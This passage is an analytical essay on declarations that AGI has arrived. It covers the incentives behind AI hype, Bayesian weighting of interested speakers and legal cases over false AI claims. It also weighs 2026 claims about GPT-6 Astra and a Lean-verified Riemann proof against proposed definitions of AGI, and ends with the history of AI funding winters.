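Journalists gain readers by declaring early, and they rarely suffer for it. For example, people still repeat the forecast that Marvin Minsky disowned, although Muehlhauser found plain errors in the 1970 *Life* article that contained it, including a reference to "Ronald" Turing. The reporter also described a robot called Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that the team had been changing computer systems during the visit and had never demonstrated anything.

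An article can open with exaggeration even when the rest of its reporting is accurate. Winston's complaint comes from a 1982 *Fortune* article whose opening compared genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and raised the question of whether a breakthrough was near. Most of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple, narrow programs to work. Muehlhauser guesses that the opening was just a hook.

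Some of the hype that reporters print comes from press releases. *Study Points to Press Releases as Sources of Hype* (Woolston, 2014) describes research that traced much of the exaggeration in health news to university press releases, which the scientists had almost always approved. The proportions may differ for AI, but the route from laboratory to press office to newspaper is similar.

A politician can use a claim that advanced AI is near to justify a grand project, and the claim may come from a foreign rival. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States and Britain responded with their own programmes before anyone could know whether the plan would work. Belsunces Gonçalves sees the same logic in current talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China, and in Donald Trump's endorsement of Stargate, a huge programme of data centres.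 Voters could blame a politician for the wasted money, but a ten-year plan outlasts most terms of office.

Critics can gain as well. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims and turns them into a warning. For example, a promoter says that an AI system will soon replace every lawyer, and a critic replies that this would be a disaster for young lawyers. Both have told the public that the system works. The critic gets an audience and perhaps a research grant, and seldom has to explain later why the system didn't replace lawyers.

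The same person may even promote AI and warn about it. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned of the dangers of AGI while also backing Worldcoin, an identity and payments venture that is promoted as infrastructure for a world with advanced AI. But having something to sell doesn't make a warning insincere, and some people have made sacrifices to give one. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Vinsel's objection also applies only to critics who assume that the technology works as advertised, not to those who warn of an unlikely disaster.

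### Deep hype and the six traps

Belsunces Gonçalves coined "deep hype" for promises so large and distant that hardly anyone can check them. Ordinary hype surrounds a product, lasts a year or two, and fades when people try the product. Deep hype can last for decades because its promoters promise to transform civilisation but set no date. He lists nine uncertainties that sustain it in the case of AGI, each of which lets promoters revise the promise without withdrawing it. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

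The description fits much of what company leaders have said. In September 2024 Altman put superintelligence perhaps "a few thousand days" away, and by January 2025 he was saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The causal claims have less support. Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting dates often reflect funding cycles, but he does not compare the dates of predictions with those of funding rounds, which would be the obvious test. He treats AGI as technically infeasible, though that is part of what is in dispute. He also misdates the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a pause in training large models, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May.

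Deep hype explains forecasts better than it explains declarations. A forecast's date can be pushed back repeatedly, but saying "AGI is here" invites people to test the claim. A company that benefits from an open-ended promise therefore has a reason to stop just short of declaring that AGI has arrived, which is roughly what OpenAI did in its hedged statement about Astra.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues are more concerned with the harm to research. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

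| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal | News reports that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals let almost any result count as support | Calling a model's ability to link objects with their context "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | A choice about what society should want passes for a technical matter | Purely formal definitions of "universal intelligence" |
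| Goal lottery | Money, incentives or luck select a goal with little merit | Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark |
| Generality debt | Developers put off deciding what a system is for | Papers that rely on "generality" and never define it |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and outside experts have no say in the goals | Claims that AI can replace specialists, reported without asking the specialists |

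Under the goal lottery, a researcher who tops a benchmark wins prestige and money whether or not the score predicts anything outside the test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that even Chollet's ARC puzzles avoid this problem, because media attention turns them into another race for the top score.

One response is to define AGI better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that an improved account might avoid the traps, but they think the word has so many utopian and apocalyptic associations that careful definitions can't control how people understand it. They would rather have researchers pursue many specific goals. They may be right about the word, but it's less clear that dropping it would change much, since the financial rewards would remain and promoters can already use "superintelligence" instead.

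### How much a declaration should change a listener's mind

A listener can take a speaker's interests into account without dismissing the speaker. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how. Suppose a listener puts the chance that AGI has arrived at 10%. A laboratory then declares that it has. If AGI had arrived, the laboratory would say so 90% of the time. But it is eager, and would also say so 60% of the time if AGI had not arrived. Then

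P(arrived | declared) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

In 1,000 such situations, AGI would have arrived in 100, and the laboratory would declare it in 90 of those. It would also make false declarations in 540 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 630 declarations would be true, so an announcement should raise a listener's estimate that AGI has arrived only from 10% to about 14%.

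Now suppose a more careful laboratory would make a false declaration in only 5% of the 900 cases where advanced AI had not arrived. It would make 45 false declarations, so 90 of its 135 declarations would be true, or about 67%. Both laboratories are equally good at announcing a real arrival, so the difference comes entirely from how often they would declare one that hadn't happened.

By the same method, if the eager laboratory says nothing, the probability falls from 10% to under 3%, so its silence is stronger evidence than its announcement. A second eager laboratory that independently reaches the same conclusion raises the probability only from 14% to 20%. If it is repeating the first one's press release, the probability should not rise at all. Criti-hype creates the same problem, because a listener may count the promoter and the critic as two independent sources when the critic is relying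 on the promoter.

A claim that AGI has arrived is stronger evidence when it comes from someone with a reason to deny it. Suppose that when a company has built AGI, a competitor would concede this only 30% of the time, and that when the company hasn't, the competitor would wrongly concede it 1% of the time. If the company has built AGI in 100 of 1,000 situations, the competitor would make 30 true concessions and 9 false ones, so a concession would raise the probability of AGI from 10% to about 77%.

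These percentages are invented, and nobody can look up how often a given company would make a false declaration. The calculation also assumes that the announcement comes without evidence. If the laboratory publishes results that outsiders can reproduce, a listener should judge those results, and the laboratory's motives matter much less.

### What the law punishes

Penalties for false claims could make people who are eager to declare early more careful. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, settled cases against two investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their personal data to help choose investments, but the SEC found that it did not have this capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting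 or denying the findings.

In a more serious case, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud in April 2025. According to the indictment, he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when the true rate of automation was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. A penalty the size of Delphia's would hardly deter someone who could raise $40 million on a false claim, but the threat of prison might.

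Other American cases from 2025 follow the same pattern. In January the SEC found that Presto Automation had said its voice system removed the need for people to take orders at drive-through restaurants, when the vast majority of orders still needed human help. In April the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found 53% accuracy. DoNotPay's claim to sell "the world's first robot lawyer" comes closest to a declaration of arrival, though for a single profession. The FTC completed a settlement with the company, which had not tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

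None of these cases depended on a claim about general intelligence, which would be much harder to punish. A prosecutor can count how many orders a person typed, but to show that "we have built AGI" is false, they would first have to establish what the company meant. American courts also tend to excuse vague boasting, on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on it, and a 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with proper warnings. Opinions get some protection too, although the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a company's share-registration documents can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis.

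This gives companies an incentive to be vague. A company that states its definition of AGI, names its tests and publishes the scores has made claims that regulators can prove false. One that says only that a new era has begun tells the public less but faces less legal risk.

### When the interested speaker is right

A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to exaggerate. The people who gain most from a declaration have often used the system for months before anyone outside the company. They know which tests it failed and how much help it needed, and they may have seen a stronger, unreleased model. An outside critic with no financial interest may have had only a few conversations with last year's model.

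Disinterested experts have also been wrong about AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, for decades and for reasons that turned out to be misguided. Anyone who discounted the researchers who kept promoting it, because their careers depended on its success, would have missed the field's most important development.

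The early history of AI offers a case on the other side. At a 1961 panel, John McCarthy and Minsky, two of the world's best-informed people on AI, tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more optimistic. Pierce admitted he was no expert on computers, but he answered McCarthy point by point. When Minsky offered to bet on what machines would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Pierce judged the timing better, and he later chaired the committee whose 1966 report damaged machine translation.

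Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the optimists at the time if he had studied the field for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have come closer to the views of Pierce and of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who knew the field well and expected slow progress. This is only his guess about himself, made with hindsight, but it suggests that outsiders can partly make up for insiders' advantage by looking at the work itself.

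It also matters which insider is speaking. In a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people closest to the technical work were often less certain of the technology than committed supporters further away. An engineer who has watched a model fail may therefore be a more reliable source than the executive who announces it, though the public usually hears from the executive.

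## The declarations of 2023 to 2026 and the evidence for them

Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, made the first big declaration of the chatbot era. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an account of their trials with an early version of GPT-4. They wrote that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. Their definition of intelligence, taken from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and learning from experience.

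Bubeck and colleagues based their claim on a long series of unusual requests. For example, they asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three. It is hard to believe the model had memorised an answer to that, but outsiders couldn't check, because OpenAI had not said what was in the training data. Nor could they repeat the trials, because the public never got the version that Microsoft's team had used. Bubeck and colleagues also conceded that GPT-4 planned poorly and couldn't learn from experience, so it fell short of their own definition. Their description of the model as "incomplete" has held up well, as it later scored 27% on the ten-ability scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

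In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the claim without qualification in an essay titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the day with ENIAC, a slow and awkward computer from 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison suggests an answer to Morris and colleagues' complaint about unreliable models, which is that the first machine of its kind can work badly.

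In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote of OpenAI's o3, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He offered no definition, but invited readers to ask the model many questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. A preview of o3 had scored 75.7% on Chollet's grid puzzles the previous December, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet said at the time that the preview was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. The version OpenAI released scored about 53% at its medium setting, and under 3% on a harder second edition of the puzzles that ordinary people could mostly solve.

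### Sequoia's "ability to figure things out"

In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, which held shares in OpenAI, published a post called *2026: This is AGI*. They defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and said it required knowledge from training, reasoning, and the ability to keep working on a problem by trying something, checking the result and trying again. They thought coding agents had recently acquired the last of these. They also described an agent that spends half an hour searching for a job candidate, dropping poor leads and following better ones, much as a recruiter would.

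The definition has no threshold. A maze-solving program also figures things out, so a reader needs to know which things, how often and with how much help. Grady and Huang admitted that their wording was imprecise and would settle no philosophical debate, but argued that a person with work to do only wants an AI that can get it done. That's a fair answer for a customer, but the customer then needs a success rate, which the label "AGI" doesn't provide. Sequoia's post relied partly on METR's estimates of how long a task agents can complete. METR's main measure requires agents to succeed at tasks of a given length only half the time, which few employers would accept as evidence that a person had figured out a job.

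### The Nature essay and the reply

A much more careful case appeared in Nature in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, concluded that "the long-standing problem of creating AGI has been solved". They defined general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, measured against individual people. No person is an expert in everything, so they did not require a machine to be. They also did not require it to be free of error, to work like a human mind, or to surpass everybody.

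Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels. At the lowest, a machine passes school exams and holds an ordinary conversation, and they cited GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test. At the next, it performs like an expert in several fields. Models had done this by earning gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solving graduate-level problems. The highest level is revolutionary discovery. They did not claim that any system had reached it, and they thought it unnecessary because hardly any human does.

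They also answered standard objections. They responded to the complaint that models make things up by saying that people have false memories. They argued that a model doesn't need a body to be intelligent, since nobody would deny intelligence to a being who could communicate only through text. They also replied to the objection that models need far more examples than a child does, saying that what matters is the ability a learner ends up with, however long it took to acquire. Chollet disagrees on this last point, because he measures intelligence by how little practice a learner needs. Someone who accepts his definition has to reject the essay's conclusion, or at least ask for different evidence.

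Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus wrote a reply for Nature called *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. They objected that a system can approximate the answers intelligent people give without having the ability that produces those answers in people. The philosopher Edward Feser attacked the essay's definition of intelligence instead, and Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, agreed with him, calling the definition "loose" and "hazy".

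If two students have identical marks but one has memorised twenty years of past papers, an examiner can tell them apart by setting a new kind of question. If "mere approximation" means something like memorising, new kinds of task should expose it, so experiments can settle the dispute. But if it means that the machine lacks real intelligence however well it does on every new task, no experiment can settle the dispute, and an employer has little reason to care about it. Soon after the exchange, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, released a set of such new tasks called ARC-AGI-3. The best models scored below 1%, which gave the sceptics an advantage for about five months.

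### Brockman, OpenAI and Huang on Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. At the news conference its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time". He added that "it might be about this model", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

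The company's written claims were about performance. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world, then reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking. Anyone with access to the model and the tests can challenge these figures. Brockman's remarks are a personal opinion and a guess about what future historians will say. Reports that OpenAI had declared an AGI era confused his remarks with the company's written claims, which was predictable because he was speaking at a launch as the company's president.

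Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI uses, was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Within hours Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The complaint is accurate and also applies to Brockman. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, which runs the main academic conference on AGI, found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, but Brockman didn't apply that definition.

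### ARC-AGI-3, step by step

Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence that it can deal with something new. The test consists of small games on a coloured grid, with no instructions in words. The player has to press a few keys, see what changes, work out which shape it controls and what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

ARC Prize counts moves, so a player must finish levels efficiently to score well. Under the rule it published with the test, it scores each level by dividing the human baseline by the player's number of moves and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. If the baseline is 10 moves and a machine takes 20, the machine scores (10/20)² = 25%. A machine that finishes every level by trial and error can therefore still score near zero on the whole test.

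Software called a harness connects the model to the game. The model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the harness controls what information it gets with each new picture of the grid. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's model. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning between requests. Suppose Astra works out on move 12 that touching a blue square opens a door. If its reasoning is preserved, it can use that conclusion on move 13. Otherwise, it may have to work out the rule again from what the harness has kept, and any wasted moves lower its score.

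ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results and costs for six settings of how much reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
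| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two famous scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter and 98.6% with it. The harness made far more difference than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest effort setting.

Live Science, citing Fortune, reports that an advance copy of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, but the live page gave 99.9%. The table lists 98.6% for maximum effort and 99.9% for high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to its best setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised this and other shifting figures as "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under slightly different conditions until the score peaks. Choosing the best of six settings would be a mild case of this, and the difference here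 was 1.3 points.

The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with a rival's model, because competitors can't use OpenAI's adapter. The adapter score seems more relevant for judging what Astra can do, since human players are allowed to remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Nothing in the description of the adapter suggests that it contains hints about the games.

ARC Prize does not regard either score as proof of AGI, and it said before Astra existed that even a near-perfect score would not be proof. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and closed, so everything that matters is on the screen. A manager dealing with a late supplier has neither advantage. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in how efficiently a model learns. In Information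 Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh said that the test covers only one part of general intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole.

### Astra against the other proposed tests

AGI Society tried to supply the definitions that Brockman and Huang had left out. It compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950 and found good evidence on some abilities and none on others. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Its list also includes Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine does the jobs people are paid to do, and the coffee test, in which it enters an unfamiliar kitchen and makes coffee. Astra has no body,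 so it could attempt the coffee test only through a robot.

The organisation also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The result is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra is AGI.

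On tests closer to office work, Astra did well but far from perfectly. OpenAI reported scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which has agents carry out business processes across several applications. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Astra 61 on its general index at launch, the same score as OpenAI's previous model. Astra also fell in the ranking on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 still count, but it would be odd for a newly arrived general intelligence to do no better than its predecessor on a broad index.

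Marcus prefers a tougher standard. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet on ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and producing a book good enough for a Pulitzer prize. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. After Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had yet managed any of them, in a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he had earlier helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability definition and several tasks in the bet look more like tests of superintelligence. The accusation is fair for the Pulitzer task, since very few people could win the prize, but not for the film task, which most teenagers could do.

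The ten-ability scale would be a better test of Brockman's and Huang's claims, but the latest score in the 2025 paper is 57%, for GPT-5, which is a year older than Astra. Astra would probably score higher. But a harness that keeps a model's reasoning during one game doesn't supply the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked, and without that memory, a model with full marks on the other nine abilities would score only 90%.

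### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

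ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, those with a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to any given size never strays far from a known estimate.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. The code came to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called a "massive unreadable travesty of slop", according to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*.

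Lean's checker, or kernel, is a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the basic axioms or from something already proved. Claude, like any language model, can make a plausible mistake in an argument, but plausibility doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts a step. A proof that passes can still mislead if its author stated the wrong theorem, slipped in an extra assumption, or exploited a bug in the checker.

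Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, looked for all of these. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he compiled every file without error and confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as already defined in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran it through separately written checkers, which are unlikely to all have the same bug. The groups behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

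The verified code also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not for all L-functions, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing did not indicate doubt about the proof.

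One persistent critic, Jennifer Nielsen, who says she is a graduate student in physics, claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a potentially fatal flaw. On 23 November she said that the code did not prove the hypothesis at all. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes how people who think recent AI is mostly hype spread her claims. He also reports that the experts still consider the proof sound. Overturning it would require a fault in the theorem's definition, in the axioms or in every checker at once.

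A more serious complaint is that nobody yet understands the argument. Alpöge admits that parts of it are outside his expertise. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof its author did not fully understand. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Both remarks concern the proof's value to mathematicians and don't count against its correctness or the ability needed to find it.

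### The human share of the work

Some of the credit belongs to people and to other AI models. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a related result about prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the main problem was no closer to a solution. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, and Alpöge began his intensive work that day. He and Claude had their breakthrough by 15 November and the generalised result a day later.

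*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler "toy setting" and steered the work to the right analogous case. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". He credits the model with dozens of striking ideas, including the length of a chain of mathematical transformations that the argument depends on. The general strategy comes from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem decades earlier.

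Alpöge was an unusually expert user. He has a doctorate in number theory from Princeton and had told a television interviewer after college that his dream was to prove this theorem. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The comparison leaves open how well the model would have done alone. Someone could test this by giving the same model the problem without Alpöge's guidance, or with guidance from a less gifted mathematician. Outsiders can't easily do so because the announcement did not identify the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

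We also have only Alpöge's account of who did what. He works for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before, and he called the timing "horrible" because he knew how it would look. But an author who wanted credit for himself would be unlikely to exaggerate his assistant's contribution, and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on his account.

On the same day, the Rome-based mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages, on which he had worked for almost 12 years without AI. He said it was not fit for submission. Conrad, who had supervised his doctorate, thought it credible and without major gaps. If the proof holds up, one determined person was able to prove the hypothesis without AI, and the case for superhuman intelligence will rest more on the speed of Alpöge and Claude, who needed six weeks, than on the theorem itself.

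### Musk's declaration and LeCun's answer

On 22 November Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, replied to a joke about the proof with "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines far beyond human ability drive technological change. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post identified no model and contained no evidence, although he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before.

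Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that the world still had no "level-5" cars, which can drive themselves anywhere and in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an untrained eight-year-old can, and called the result "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". In replies collected by NDTV (2026), one user pointed out that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

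LeCun's examples are better evidence that AI learns inefficiently than that it isn't superintelligent, because most definitions of superintelligence cover only cognitive tasks. A brilliant mathematician who couldn't drive would still be brilliant. But Musk needed to show that AI was superior to humans in almost every cognitive field, and he had a result from only one. His word "unequivocal" makes the claim harder to defend.

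Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the argument that Musk left out. He wrote that the hardest problems in nearly every other field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back. He said what remains is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", as Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reported. He considers AI research easier than the hypothesis too, so he thinks machines could soon improve themselves. He urged companies not to hand society over to the machines.

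Wang's argument depends on ranking all intellectual problems on a single scale of difficulty. Mitchell's point about charades was that machines and people find different things hard, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the toughest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics also has the unusual advantage that a computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones without human help. There is no such checker for a wedding, a diplomatic dispute or a business strategy.

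Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, made a narrower argument that this objection doesn't refute. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", and he thinks that includes improving AI. He also noted that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so sceptics can't say that enthusiasts chose the problem after seeing which one a machine could solve. Forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Its early arrival is a good reason to expect faster progress, at least in fields with reliable checks, but a much weaker reason to say that superintelligence is already here.

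### What the evidence supports on each definition

| Definition | Most relevant evidence by November 2026 | Does it support a declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Generality (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Language models handle an open-ended range of topics and tasks | Yes, since 2023 |
| "Competent" level (Morris and colleagues) | Astra's results in software, science and computer use | Probably, but the choice of tasks decides it |
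| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5's 57%, with nothing for long-term memory | No |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 | In part |
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | No |
| Transformative AI | The Riemann proof | Too early to tell |
| Superintelligence | The Riemann proof | No, though perhaps in parts of mathematics |

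The entry for efficient learning changed most during 2026. Live Science reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average, which would have seemed very unlikely in March. But Chollet's definition also takes account of what a learner knew and had practised beforehand, and Astra had far more preparation than any person before its first game. The test uses unfamiliar games to limit that advantage, but it can't remove a general skill at puzzles that a model may have gained through enormous amounts of practice.

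Agents that scored better on these tests would still fall short of what paid work requires. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, but an agent that completes 41% of business processes needs someone to find and repair the other 59%. That person may have to check every result, because nothing marks which ones failed.

The Riemann proof is unusually hard to judge against the strictest definition of superintelligence, by Genewein and colleagues, which compares an AI with a huge team of experts working for ten years. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so Claude may have come close to that standard on this one problem. But those mathematicians never worked as one coordinated team, and Claude had Alpöge's help.

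## Funding booms and collapses after promises failed

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI after disappointed expectations. By the usual account, there have been two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 well into the 1990s, and both happened because researchers promised too much. Technology's Stories, an online history magazine, gives this explanation for the first, saying that DARPA, then called ARPA, "sobered up" and began to cut funding because the promised thinking machines failed to appear. The term comes from a 1984 panel chaired by Drew McDermott, where researchers described a chain reaction in which the field loses confidence, then the press does, funders pull out and serious research ends.

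If that history is right, funders cut because the promises had failed, and the cuts stopped the research. Five episodes offer a test.

| Episode | Promise | Turning point | Money | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Readable English from Russian papers, with no human editor | A US committee's report, 1966 | About $20 million spent over ten years | Most American work on the subject |
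| British AI | Robots and programs with general abilities | The Lighthill report, 1973 | No agreed figure | Large new projects, until 1982 |
| American university AI | Machines that plan and understand speech | DARPA's cuts in the early 1970s | Contracts worth $2–3 million a year | Open-ended research at a few laboratories |
| Expert systems | Software with a specialist's judgement | Collapse of the Lisp machine market, 1987 | An industry worth about $500 million | Most Lisp machine makers and many corporate projects |
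| Japan's Fifth Generation | Computers that converse, translate and reason | The project's end in 1992 | More than $400 million | The planned line of computers |

### ALPAC and the price of a translator

In the decade after the Georgetown–IBM demonstration, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for machine translation. In 1964 their joint working group appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. ALPAC (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. One of its samples, produced by essentially the Georgetown system, rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

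The committee's stronger evidence included an experiment in which people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When an editor had corrected the translations, the comprehension gap shrank to 13%, but editing eliminated the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. The edited machine translations also took longer, at 109 days for an average document.

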